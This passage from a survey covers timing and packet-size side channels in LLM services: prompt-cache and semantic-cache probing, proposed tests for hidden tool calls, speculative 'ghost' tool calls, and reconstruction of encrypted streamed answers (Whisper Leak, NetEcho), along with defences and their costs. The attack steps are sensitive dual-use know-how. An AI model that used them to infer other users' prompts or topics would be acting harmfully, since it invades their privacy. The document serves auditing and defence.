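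The case for traffic analysis is fairly weak on a computer that the company manages, because the company can check directly which agents are installed and which services they contact. This gives a clearer answer than a classifier that labels fewer than half of the steps correctly. Traffic analysis is more useful where a detector on the machine can't monitor the agent, such as inside a virtual machine or on an employee's personal laptop connected to the office Wi-Fi. But employees also have the strongest claim to privacy on their personal laptops.

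## Prompt-cache audits: testing a remote service by timing alone

An ordinary customer of a remote service, unlike an on-path observer, can choose the requests, send hundreds of them and compare the delays. The best worked example of this method concerns prompt caches, but much of it also applies to tool calls.

A server with a prompt cache keeps the intermediate results of processing a prompt after the response ends. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the results for the shared beginning, called the prefix, and processes only the rest. This is a cache hit, and it usually shortens the time to first token. A prompt with a new beginning is a miss. The match has to start at the first token, so "Plan a trip to Rome in June" shares a prefix with "Plan a trip to Rome in May", but "Please plan a trip to Rome in May" doesn't. (Real caches usually need much longer matches.)

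If all customers share one cache, a fast response to a guessed prompt suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

### The audit of 17 providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for this leak in September and early October 2024. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which made each letter one token. Two such prompts had practically no chance of sharing a noticeable prefix.

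To time a cache miss, the researchers sent a new random prompt. To time an expected hit, they sent a random prompt from a victim account, then used an attacker account to send a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. They limited the output to one token, so the total response time was also the time to first token. The two kinds of timed request matched in prompt length, type of content and answer length, and differed only in whether someone had already sent the prefix.

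A provider may have many servers with separate caches, so the attacker's request may reach a different server from the victim's. Gu and colleagues therefore had the victim send each prompt once, then 5 times, then 25 times, stopping when they detected caching. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, so that a period of heavy server load would not mainly affect one kind.

They ran the tests in four stages and continued with a provider only if the previous stage had detected caching:

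1. The same user sends an identical prompt again.
2. The same user sends a prompt with the same prefix and a new ending.
3. Another user in the same organisation sends it.
4. A user in another organisation sends it.

A test with 25 victim requests per timing used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 across the chat models tested.

### From 500 timings to a verdict

Gu and colleagues compared the timings with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which doesn't assume that delays follow a bell curve. For every time *t*, let *F*<sub>hit</sub>(*t*) be the share of expected hits that took no longer than *t*, and *F*<sub>miss</sub>(*t*) the same share for misses. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

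$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right]$$

If caching made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be the p-value. With *n* timings of each kind, it is approximately

$$p \approx e^{-nD^2}$$

Suppose that 70% of the expected hits but only 40% of the misses arrived within 0.4 seconds, and that the gap between the two percentages was no wider at any other time. Then *D* is 0.30, and with 250 timings of each kind *p* is about 2 in 10 billion.

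Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10<sup>−8</sup>, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27. At the common threshold of 5%, one in twenty tests of a service without a cache would wrongly detect a cache. The team made the threshold even stricter when they ran several versions of a test, since each version is another chance of a false alarm.

A very small p-value shows that the two sets of delays differ, but a single response can still be hard to classify. Gu and colleagues measured how well single responses could be classified using average precision, which is the share of responses labelled as hits that are correct, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. It was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An auditor could therefore be nearly certain that a service had a shared cache, even though an attacker with one response would often be wrong.

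### Seven shared caches, and what changed

The audit detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache across all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. This matches the two companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method worked.

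These results describe the services as they were in autumn 2024. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers that October, and at least five made changes. OpenAI, for instance, stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. According to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, providers have since restricted sharing to a single account. Google Cloud's *prompt caching* documentation likewise states that one project can't use another's caches for Claude models.

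An intermediary can undo this separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) describes a similar audit of OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, run in November and December 2025. None of the three shared caches between accounts when Fahey used them directly. But OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, used its own account with each provider by default, so its customers shared caches. Timing alone revealed this only for Fireworks, where cache hits were 42 milliseconds faster on average. For Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from the number of cached tokens that the service reported. Fahey found no sharing when customers supplied their own provider accounts.

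The Groq result shows that a timing audit can miss a real cache. The same happened with DeepSeek, which reported cache hits to Gu and colleagues even though its response times showed no significant difference. Longer prompts might have revealed a difference. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, built a document summariser on DeepSeek's service and tested it with documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Misses took longer as the documents grew, while hits stayed fast. They could tell from the delay whether another user had submitted a particular document, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false alarm rate.

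A cache hit can be slower than a miss. In Fahey's direct test of Groq with a single account, expected hits took 0.77 seconds on average and misses 0.46, so a test only for faster hits would not have detected the difference.

Detecting a shared cache is also much easier than reading other people's prompts. Gu and colleagues could use a new random prompt for every timing, but an attacker checking whether someone sent a particular text has to send that text, which puts it in the cache. The next probe may then hit because of the attacker's own request. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, so they couldn't recover prompts token by token. In *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier version of the study, they add that OpenAI allowed hits only in steps of 128 tokens beyond the first 1,024, which made such recovery nearly impossible.

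*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that an agent's cached prefix often includes the list of available tools. A cache hit on that list would suggest that someone had recently used the agent, but not that the agent had called any of the tools.

### A protocol for tool calls

A customer could use the same design to test whether an agent makes undisclosed tool calls. The protocol below is a proposal, not a published experiment.

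Suppose the customer suspects that a chatbot searches the web for current information. To test this, the customer sends 500 prompts in random order, 250 asking for the present temperature in a named city and 250 asking for a city's latitude, and measures the time to the first visible token. All the prompts have the same number of tokens and ask for a single number, and each names a different city. After every few prompts, the customer also sends a control request that never needs a tool, such as "Reply with OK".

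Song and colleagues used a similar control when they timed prompt-cache hits on their own server. They timed each guess alongside a prompt that they knew would miss, and classified the difference between the two delays. A single comparison detected 88% of hits with a 10% false alarm rate. Ten comparisons per guess detected 99% of hits with a 0.3% false alarm rate.

| Control | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
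| Prompts of equal length | Most of the difference in prompt processing | Differences in how long the model reasons |
| A new city each time | Most reuse of earlier results | Results stored because of other users |
| Random order | Bias from busy periods | The extra variation they cause |
| Interleaved control requests | Changes in load that affect every request | Delays at the search service |
| One-number answers | Most of the difference in answer length | Time spent writing the tool request |
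| A trial on an agent with known tool use | Doubt that the method can detect a call | Differences between that agent and the target |

A customer who wants to time tool calls can't use the audit's one-token limit, because a model needs more than one token to write a tool request.

For the trial with known tool use, the customer could send the same prompts to a developer interface that reports tool calls, to check that the temperature questions trigger a search and the latitude questions don't. Without this check, a negative result means little, because the model may have answered from memory. *Governing the KV Cache* describes the same problem in cache measurements: if the cache silently serves a request that was supposed to miss, there appears to be no leak. The customer should also compare two sets of latitude questions with each other. If their delays differ, something other than the tool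 is affecting them.

None of these controls removes the effect of hidden reasoning. A model may spend longer reasoning about a temperature question because it has to decide whether to search and what to search for. Repeating the test doesn't help, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic difference. The customer could add difficult puzzles that need no tool, to see how much delay reasoning alone can cause. If the product lets users switch off search, the customer could also send the temperature questions with search on and with it off. That is a better comparison, but the model may reason differently when search is off.

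The number of prompts needed depends on how much the delays vary. Setting *p* to 10<sup>−8</sup> in the formula above gives

$$n \approx \frac{18.4}{D^2}$$

If both sets of delays are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, a tool call that adds 2.5 seconds produces a gap of about 0.47, so roughly 85 prompts of each kind would be enough. A call that adds 1 second produces a gap of only 0.20 and would require about 470 of each.

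A positive result would be evidence that the agent calls a tool for this sort of question, but it wouldn't show which tool, how many times or when. Because the test compares groups, it also can't show whether a particular response used a tool, which is the harder problem facing a caller to a voice agent.

### Reused answers and reused tool results

A prompt cache reuses only the processing of the prompt, so the model still writes a new answer. A semantic cache stores the answer. When a new question arrives, the cache compares it by meaning with earlier questions, much as dense retrieval compares a query with documents. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets the stored answer within milliseconds, without the model or any tool having to run.

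A fast reply may therefore still contain an answer that needed a tool, because the agent may have searched the web for an earlier question and reused the answer. If someone else asked that question, the fast reply also reveals something about that person.

Song and colleagues tested this on a local chatbot built with LangChain, a framework for LLM applications, and the semantic cache GPTCache. The attacker tried to learn whether someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness, such as Alice with heart disease. In each round, the victim sent one question about that person and illness, one about the same person with another illness, one about another person with the same illness, and two unrelated questions. The attacker then sent up to five differently worded probes and looked for a fast reply.

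| Victim's question | Flagged with one probe | Flagged with five probes |
|---|---|---|
| Right person, right illness | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Right person, wrong illness | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Wrong person, right illness | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

With five probes, the false alarm rate averaged 5.6%, but the false alarms were concentrated where they could do the most harm. In about one case in seven, the attacker would have linked the right person to the wrong illness.

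The attacker's own questions also entered the cache, so Song and colleagues had to send 1,000 unrelated questions after each round to push them out. They did not attack a commercial semantic cache. They found from documentation that Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Alibaba offered semantic caching in August 2024, but that doesn't show that any of these caches served one customer's answers to another.

An agent can also cache the result of a tool call and let the model write a fresh answer. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores tool results for reuse but excludes actions such as sending a message. In one set of film recommendation tasks, more than 40% of the tool calls were repeats. By default, the system keeps real-time data for 60 seconds and static knowledge for an hour. Zhai and colleagues put a typical search at 0.7 to 2 seconds. A cached result would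 remove most of that time, but the model would still need time to write its answer.

If users shared such a cache, an unusually fast search could reveal that someone had made the same search within the past hour. No published study appears to have tested whether cached tool results leak in this way. Evidence from prompt and semantic caches makes the risk plausible, but its size is unknown. An attacker would have to detect a difference of perhaps a second in a response time that also depends on the model.

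### Hiding cache hits

The simplest defence, which Gu and colleagues recommended, is to give each user a separate cache. They expected this to keep most of the speed benefit because different users rarely send the same long prefix. That may not hold for agents, since many users of one agent share its instructions and tool definitions. Two defences from 2026 keep a shared cache and delay the response after a hit so that it looks like a miss. The server still saves computing time, but the user has to wait.

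*Mirage* adds the delay only when someone seems to be probing. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first continuation runs at full speed, but a second one soon after triggers the delay. Mirage then raises the time to first token to roughly the slow end of the range for cache misses and shifts the rest of the stream by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between tokens.

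With Mirage, the median time to first token on ordinary public prompts stayed within 1.5% of the undefended figure. A first visit to a sensitive prefix took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without the defence, but 418 milliseconds during an attack. On the largest of three models, Mirage reduced the success rate of an attack that guessed the next token from 92.4% to 0.2%.

A version of Mirage for semantic caches looks for users who ask about many different subjects in quick succession. Stored answers arrived 70 to 450 milliseconds sooner than new ones, and without a defence an attacker could pick the victim's topic from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Mirage reduced the success rate to between 4% and 13%, about the same as guessing.

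Mirage lets the first probe through by design. This matters little if the attacker is trying to recover a long secret piece by piece, but one probe may be enough to check whether someone has uploaded a known document.

Sun and Xiao's system, Isonomy, protects the first probe too. It estimates which server would have handled each request without the hidden hit and when the response would have been ready, then holds the response until about then. Sun and Xiao measured the leak on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The leak from a single probe was up to 0.98 without protection and at most 0.07 with Isonomy. For the longest prefixes, however, they had too few probes to rule out a leak of around 0.2.

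In its faster mode, Isonomy kept 98.4% of the throughput of an unprotected shared cache, compared with 94.5% for a separate cache for each account. The median time to first token after a cache hit rose by 0.28 seconds.

Delaying the response to a cache hit may not hide the hit, because the time it saves also speeds up other requests. Sun and Xiao (2026) showed this in *Where the Savings Go*, using an idle server running the open-source program vLLM. When one request reused 1,024 tokens, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker could therefore send a probe followed by unrelated requests and detect the hit from the timing of those requests, even if the server delayed the probe's response.

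That attack depends on the attacker's requests waiting in the same queue. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao tested whether this happens on Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's commercial services. They sent a long or short prompt, chosen at random, followed by an unrelated short request. The first request's delay distinguished long from short prompts well, with scores of 0.79 to almost 1, which shows that the test could detect a difference when there was one. The unrelated request's delay scored about zero, with upper bounds no higher than 0.04.

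Neither defence hides a tool call. A provider can disguise a cache hit, which makes a response faster, by waiting a fraction of a second before responding. But a tool call makes a response slower, so the provider would have to delay every response that didn't use a tool, often by a second or more.

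## Tool calls issued early to save time

Developers can shorten the pause caused by a tool call by starting the call before the agent asks for it, rather than delaying other responses to disguise the pause. They do this for speed rather than privacy, but it removes part of the delay that a timing attacker measures. It also sends outside services requests that the agent may never need.

A speculative tool call is one that the software around the model issues before the agent has decided it needs the result. The software predicts the agent's next call, sends it, and stores the result while the model is still reasoning or the user is still talking. Under the usual rule, given in *Speculate While You Reason* (2026), the agent gets the stored result at once if it makes exactly the predicted call. Otherwise the software discards the result and runs the new call normally.

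### Guessing the next call

An earlier guess saves more time but is more often wrong. In Bai and colleagues' tests of SPORK, a model that had generated a single token could predict which tool it would call with 74.6% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the benchmark. It was much worse at predicting the arguments. On one set of questions that required web searches, the predicted arguments matched the eventual call only 7.6% of the time at the start of the model's reasoning, 61.0% after four fifths of it, and 97.5% at the end, when there was little time left to save.

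Wasted calls are therefore common. When Bai and colleagues ran 155 tasks with simulated database tools and no filter for unlikely guesses, SPORK made 154 calls that the agent didn't use. In *Speculative Actions* (2025), Ye, Ahuja and colleagues used faster models to predict an agent's next action. The predictions were right at most 55% of the time but still cut delays by up to 20%.

The consequences of a wrong guess depend on where the call goes. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs a coding agent's predicted commands in isolated copies of its working environment. An unneeded test run uses some computing time but reveals nothing to outsiders, unless the command uses the network. A web search has already reached another company by the time the guess proves wrong.

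### A search that runs while the user talks

*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice assistant that runs on a Samsung phone and sends its web searches to an outside service. Simple rules check the partial transcript after six words, then after every five more words or when the speaker pauses. They split the transcript into clauses and start a search for each one that seems to need it, so a request for the weather, nearby restaurants and an exchange rate can trigger three searches before the user has finished speaking. The software then adds the results to the model's prompt. If something is missing, the model can still request a search itself.

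In one example, the user spoke for 15 seconds and the request needed about 10 seconds of searching. The silence between the end of the user's speech and the assistant's first sound fell from 17 seconds to 8. Suppose, for simplicity, that the assistant's other work took 7 seconds and all came after the search. The figures then fit a search that started 6 seconds into the request:

| Event | Search after speech | Search during speech |
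|---|---|---|
| User starts speaking | 0 s | 0 s |
| Search starts | 15 s | 6 s |
| User stops speaking | 15 s | 15 s |
| Search finishes | 25 s | 16 s |
| Assistant starts speaking | 32 s | 23 s |
| Silence after the user's speech | 17 s | 8 s |

The search takes 10 seconds either way, but in the second case 9 of them pass while the user is talking. Jung and colleagues don't give the actual start time, and part of the saving may have come from the model no longer having to write a search request.

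Galbraith (2026), in *When Does Streaming Tool Use Help?*, gives a formula for how much of a call speech can hide. If the tool takes *L* seconds, and the user keeps talking for *R* seconds after saying enough to determine the right query, the hidden part is the smaller of *L* and *R*. What remains in the silence is

$$\max(0,\; L - R)$$

Some of the tool's delay still shows in the response time when the tool is slow, the request is short, or the decisive word comes last, as when a user asks who makes a console and names the console only at the end. Galbraith tested 1,371 questions at a pace of three words per second. For a tool that takes 0.6 seconds, 73.9% of the questions left enough time to hide at least 80% of the call. Hiding a 10-second search completely would require 30 words after the decisive one, and few questions have that many.

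The typical saving on the phone was also much smaller than in the example. The median silence fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds, and only 47.7% of the required tool results were ready when the model needed them, so a listener could probably still detect many searches. Jung and colleagues don't report the silences with and without a search separately, so their figures don't show how much harder detection became.

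When a remainder survives, it is poor evidence of which tool ran. One extra second could come from a 10-second search that started early or a 1-second search that started after the user stopped. The silence also no longer shows when the call began. (An agent that starts speaking before the result arrives creates a similar problem for a listener, but its tool may still start late.)

An on-path observer near the phone can still see it connect to the search service when the search starts early, and may be able to tell from the timing roughly when the user mentioned the subject. Jung and colleagues didn't test what any outside observer could infer.

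### Calls the agent never needed

Suppose a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. A speculative agent might search for tenant law, available apartments and personal loan rates, then use only the tenant law results. The operators of the apartment and loan services could infer that the user wants to move and may need money, although the user mentioned neither.

This example comes from *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026). A ghost tool call is a speculative call that an outsider could observe and that the agent then abandons. Discarding the result removes it from the agent's records but not from the logs of the service that answered. Many systems run only read-only tools early, so that a wrong guess can't send a message or change a booking. This doesn't protect privacy, because a read-only search query can still reveal what the user is thinking about.

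To define the extra disclosure, Mohammadi and colleagues compare all the calls the agent issued, *S*, with the calls it used, *C*. If *O*(*S*) is what an observer sees of the first set, and *O*(*C*) is what the observer would have seen if the agent had made only the calls in the second, the extra disclosure is

$$\Delta = O(S) \setminus O(C)$$

In the lease example, this is the apartment search and the loan request. In their tests with a language model planning the calls, the agent typically had eight candidate calls per task and abandoned 82% to 89% of them on average.

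Their remedy is a privacy contract, a set of rules that software applies to each call before sending it. The software first labels the call with its destination, the sensitivity of its arguments, who could observe it, and how likely the agent is to use it. It then takes one of five actions:

- Allow sends the call unchanged.
- Rewrite replaces sensitive details with generic wording and sends the result.
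- Shadow uses a trusted local substitute instead of the outside service.
- Defer holds the call until the agent commits to it.
- Block refuses the call.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a contract keeps forbidden information from an observer if every call passes through the software, the labels are correct, and the rewrites and substitutes remove what they are supposed to remove. Their prototype doesn't label arguments correctly. It gave every argument the most sensitive label, which matched a stronger language model's label only 31% of the time. The proof therefore supports the design but doesn't guarantee that the prototype protects anyone.

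### Twelve policies

The researchers generated three sets of tasks: 30 on sensitive subjects, 150 that were more varied, and 30 office tasks in which the services' addresses revealed nothing about the subject. A language model acting as the attacker saw what the services would have received and chose the user's hidden subject from a list.

For the main comparison, the candidate calls for the 150 tasks were recorded three times, and the same recordings were replayed under each of 12 policies. Random guessing would have been right 0.7% of the time.

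| Policy | Treatment of early calls | Subject identified |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sends all of them | 10.4% |
| No-Spec | Makes none | 8.0% |
| SIA | Sends only read-only calls | 12.4% |
| ACL | Sends only calls to approved tools | 10.4% |
| Late-Scrub | Cleans the record afterwards | 10.4% |
| Pre-Scrub | Removes personal details from free text first | 11.8% |
| Taint | Blocks calls containing text from sensitive sources | 7.8% |
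| Taint-F | Tracks sensitive information field by field | 7.1% |
| Gate | Holds back calls the agent is unlikely to use | 8.0% |
| Drop | Refuses calls labelled sensitive | 7.8% |
| Rewrite | Makes sensitive arguments generic | 2.9% |
| Shadow | Uses local substitutes | 0.0% |

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts read-only calls while the user is still speaking. Its rule, SIA, gave no protection here because it allows searches and lookups, which were the most revealing calls. Cleaning the record afterwards couldn't help either, because the services had already received the requests.

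Early calls raised the attacker's success rate by widely varying amounts. In a version of the 30-task test where the researchers chose the agent's calls in advance, the attacker identified 44% of the subjects without early calls and 97% with them. When a language model planned the calls, the rate rose from 34% to 49%. On the 150 tasks, it rose only from 8.0% to 10.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. How much early calls add depends on what the necessary calls already reveal.

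Rewrite and Shadow did better than making no early calls, apparently because they also disguised or replaced calls that the agent later used. In a separate run on the 150 tasks, Shadow sent no calls to outside services, which explains its perfect score. The answers were about equally good under all 12 policies, with success rates of 77% to 83%. But that test used simulated tools, so it provides little evidence of how much a vaguer query would harm the results from a real search engine.

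### The price of a faster answer

Mohammadi and colleagues also measured time and disclosure together, using the search engine DuckDuckGo for 30 tasks repeated three times:

| Early calls | Median time | Subject identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.39 s | 30.0% |
| Sent unchanged | 7.94 s | 38.9% |
| Rewritten | 8.04 s | 10.0% |
| Answered locally | 8.45 s | 0.0% |

Sending the early calls unchanged saved the user 0.45 seconds and let the attacker identify the subject in about nine more tasks out of 100. In another test, where each task started at least three calls in parallel, the time saving grew from 5.4% to 12.3%. Starting work sooner shortens the user's wait, but some of that work turns out to be unnecessary and reveals more to outside services.

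Rewriting kept most of the time saving, but it hides only the content of calls. Services could still count and time them, and on the 150 tasks they received 6.6 calls per task with rewriting, compared with 8.2 without it. This count would not match the number of calls the agent needed, because speculation adds calls. In a smaller test of nine tasks, services received 11.7 calls per task with speculation and 1.4 without it.

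In these tests, an attacker on the network path who saw only the host, port, payload size and timing identified 4% of the subjects, compared with 3.3% for guessing. The attacker's view was simulated rather than recorded from encrypted traffic, and the hostnames didn't reveal the subject, as a clinic's or a lender's might. Neither this study nor the phone study measured how well an on-path observer can detect tool calls, and this one also didn't test whether the attacker could tell which tool was used, how many calls there were or when they happened.

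### What a visited website can time

A service that receives an agent's calls directly can still use timing to infer what the agent does between them.

*Whose Agent Are You?* measured the timing of six web agents as each visited a seven-page test website 30 times. The researchers recorded the intervals between requests to the server and between actions on a page, such as clicks and key presses. ChatGPT sent requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 visits took about 700 seconds. The researchers think the agent was probably waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length during the pauses. The website could not check this, and a call to another service could have looked the same. AutoGen had the longest intervals between actions, which the researchers attribute to it calling the language model before each action.

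Using only timing from complete visits, a classifier distinguished the six agents, human visitors and three conventional web crawlers with 85.7% accuracy. The crawlers were easy to recognise, which raised the overall accuracy. The mean F1 score for the six agents was about 0.84, ranging from 0.72 for AutoGen to 0.95 for ChatGPT, while the score for humans was 0.54. Timing was much less useful early in a visit, with a macro F1 score of around 0.30 after the first few requests. Clicks, typing and mouse movements identified every agent correctly from complete visits, so a website that can record them has little need for timing.

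All the agents had the same instructions and visited the same site, and the researchers warn that timing may change with the task, network or agent version. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, found a similar limit when trying to identify which of 14 models was controlling a browser. Their classifier used both the actions and the pauses between them, but relied mainly on the pauses. It worked well when every model used the same browser-control software, but its accuracy fell to nearly chance when it was trained on one such program and tested on another. Random delays also made it less accurate, until the researchers retrained it on delayed visits.

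Speculative calls would make the intervals between an agent's requests harder to interpret. If the software sends a request before the model has done most of its reasoning, the interval before that request excludes most of the reasoning time.

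## Padding and batching streamed text: Whisper Leak and NetEcho

Several AI providers have changed how they stream answers because researchers showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper could infer parts of an encrypted answer from its packets. Most of the changes either add dummy bytes to each packet or send several tokens together. Both hide differences of a few bytes or a fraction of a second between pieces of text. A tool call can stop the text for several seconds, so these defences may leave the call almost as visible as before.

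### How streamed text leaks

A chatbot that streams its answer sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model has generated it. Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so a longer token makes a longer packet. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, found that each packet from DeepSeek's chatbot contained one token and 102 bytes of fixed data. A 107-byte packet therefore held a token of five characters. If a 109-byte packet came next, the two could spell "severability", which DeepSeek's model splits into pieces of five and seven characters, although many other pairs of tokens would fit too. (This is not the group behind AgentPrint, whose first author is also called Zhang.)

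Tokens also arrive at uneven times. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one step. Several tokens arrive together if the guesses are right, but only one arrives if the first guess is wrong. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger bursts than surprising text.

In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky exploited token lengths by training a language model to turn sequences of them into plausible sentences. According to Canale and Soulis, the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and revealed the topic of 53%.

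Carlini and Nasr's attack, from the same year, used the bursts instead. A third attack needed only the total response time. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that this time depends largely on the number of tokens in the answer, which can depend on private information, such as the target language of a translation.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes an attack that recognised users' queries from the pattern of correct and incorrect guesses in speculative decoding, and tests two defences. Random padding reduced the attack's accuracy against one form of speculative decoding from 100% to 27% in one experiment and 34% in another. Sending the tokens from several rounds of guessing together also worked well.

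### One topic among thousands of questions

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could tell when a user was asking about a particular topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, for a total of up to 21,716 queries per model. They added spaces in random places to make every query different, so that cached results wouldn't distort the timing.

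For each answer, the researchers recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the times between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings and held out 20 of the 100 wordings for testing. They scored the classifiers by essentially the same measure that Gu and colleagues used for prompt caches, average precision. Guessing would score about 50%.

The table takes the best of the three classifiers for each model:

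| | Timing alone | Size alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 28 models | 57.6% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| Median | 72.4% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Highest | 85.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 76.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |

Timing alone did better than guessing for every model, but for most of them nearly all the leaked information came from the sizes. The three Gemini models, however, sent roughly 18 to 56 tokens in each message, which hides the lengths of individual tokens, and for them timing alone worked better than size alone. For Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, the two signals worked equally well separately and clearly better together.

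These timing scores measure the rhythm of ordinary text generation. They don't show how well an eavesdropper could detect a pause for a tool.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a setting with one money-laundering conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an attacker could catch up to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. But the published percentages imply that each test contained only about 2,300 unrelated questions. Finding no false alarms in a sample that small doesn't rule out a rate of one in 2,300, or about 4.3 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who caught 5% of the target conversations would be right in only about 1% of the alarms. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a cautious reading.

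### Three defences and their costs

McDonald and Bar Or then tested three defences. Random padding adds a random amount of text to each message, so its size no longer reveals the token's length. Token batching waits for several tokens and sends them as one message. Packet injection sends each token immediately but adds fake packets of realistic sizes at random intervals.

| Defence | Model | Score before | Score after | Cost |
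|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | The first token waits for the fifth |
| Injected packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For padding, they recorded real Azure traffic with the defence on and off. They simulated the other two by altering existing recordings.

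GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, and batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. But batch size alone doesn't determine the risk. Alibaba's two Qwen models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored about 99% against them.

McDonald and Bar Or published timing-only scores for only one defence, packet injection. Across eight models, its effect ranged from none to a drop of about 8 percentage points. The score fell from 83.6% to 75.9% for GPT-4.1 nano on Azure but stayed at about 64% for Mistral Large. Injection reduced scores more for attacks that used sizes alone, with a drop of 17.9 points for xAI's Grok 3 mini. Padding shouldn't affect timing, since it doesn't change when messages are sent. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that timing explains part of the accuracy that remained after padding.

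### What providers deployed

Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, began padding its streams in March 2024 in response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. After McDonald and Bar Or notified the affected providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI added defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October.

Microsoft describes three of these defences in its announcement of the attack. OpenAI added an "obfuscation" field to its streamed responses and fills it with random text of varying length. Azure copied this, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Some other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November 2025. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in groups, but McDonald and Bar Or think these companies probably did so to reduce the number of messages rather than to protect privacy.

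Microsoft considers the attack on Azure "no longer a practical risk". That may be right for an eavesdropper looking for one rare topic, because a few false alarms are enough to make the search useless. But a score of 92.9% is still far above guessing, and would be more worrying if the topic were common.

Microsoft also suggests that worried users turn off streaming. The answer then arrives all at once, so there are no gaps within it to measure. The total response time would still include the time taken by any tool call.

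### Seven ways to deploy a chatbot

A provider's padding or batching protects only the connection over which the provider sends the text. Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on GPT-4o. OpenAI sends batched text to the company's server, which forwards it to the user one token at a time. An eavesdropper on the user's Wi-Fi sees only the second connection, which OpenAI's batching doesn't protect.

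Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common kinds of deployment and found this problem in several. They attacked all but the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves, which they considered well protected. For each of the other six, they collected answers to medical questions with ten possible diagnoses and legal questions about ten types of contract clause. They first tried to identify the topic, which guessing would get right 10% of the time, and then to reconstruct the text. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that the reconstructed answer matched the original character for character.

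| Deployment | Defence on the user's connection | Topic identified (medical / legal) | Similarity of answer (medical / legal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | None | 98.2% / 92.9% | 0.45 / 0.90 |
| DeepSeek's API | 1–3 tokens per packet | 93.7% / 88.7% | 0.38 / 0.71 |
| OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's own chatbots | Batching and padding into packets of several thousand bytes | Not attacked | Not attacked |
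| GPT-4o's API | About 2 tokens per packet | 73.0% / 80.7% | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Another company's chatbot built on GPT | None, as the batching ends at the company's server | 92.0% / 89.2% | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Chatbot behind a padding service such as Cloudflare's | None, as the padding ends at the chatbot's server | 91.6% / 89.6% | 0.48 / 0.94 |
| API of a self-hosted model | Varying number of tokens per packet | 87.4% / 85.6% | 0.33 / 0.72 |

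To reconstruct a conversation, NetEcho first identifies its topic and looks up conversations the attacker recorded earlier that had similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's computer then writes an answer in the style of those conversations, using only tokens whose lengths match the packets. A second model guesses the user's question from that answer. The attacker sends the guess to the real service, checks whether the resulting traffic resembles the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times with the improved examples.

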